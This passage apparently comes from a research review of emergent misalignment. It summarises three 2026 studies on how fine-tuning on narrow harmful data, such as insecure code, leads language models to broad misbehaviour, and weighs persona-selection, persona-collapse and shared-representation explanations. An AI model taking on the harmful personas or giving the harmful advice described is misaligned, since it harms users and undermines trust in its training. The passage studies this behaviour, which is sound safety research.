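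*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) found similar variety across 8 open models and 13 datasets. It measured eight kinds of misaligned behaviour separately, and models with similar overall rates could differ greatly in which kinds they showed. It also warns that the usual tests can count a loss of ability as misalignment. The reuse hypothesis can accommodate these differences, since fine-tuning could strengthen a model's many persona features in different proportions. But if any pattern of misbehaviour can count as some mixture of personas, the hypothesis predicts little unless researchers identify the features before forecasting the behaviour.

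Fine-tuning might also damage the model's ability to simulate distinct characters. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) contrasts this with the possibility that fine-tuning shifts the Assistant towards harmful characters. As a test, it proposes fine-tuning on harmful data while also training the model to keep its questionnaire answers unchanged when it plays other personas. If the Assistant still became harmful while the other characters stayed distinct, the better explanation would be that fine-tuning selected an existing persona. If the harm disappeared, the damage to the other characters would probably be part of the cause.

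*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) tries to explain the broad effect by how similarly the model represents different training data, and examines whether the effect is surprising given the base model. If a model already represents insecure code and harmful advice in similar ways, training on one should affect the other, even if the model has no feature for a whole character. That would still be reuse of existing representations, but it would not support the idea that an assistant's goals come from a persona.
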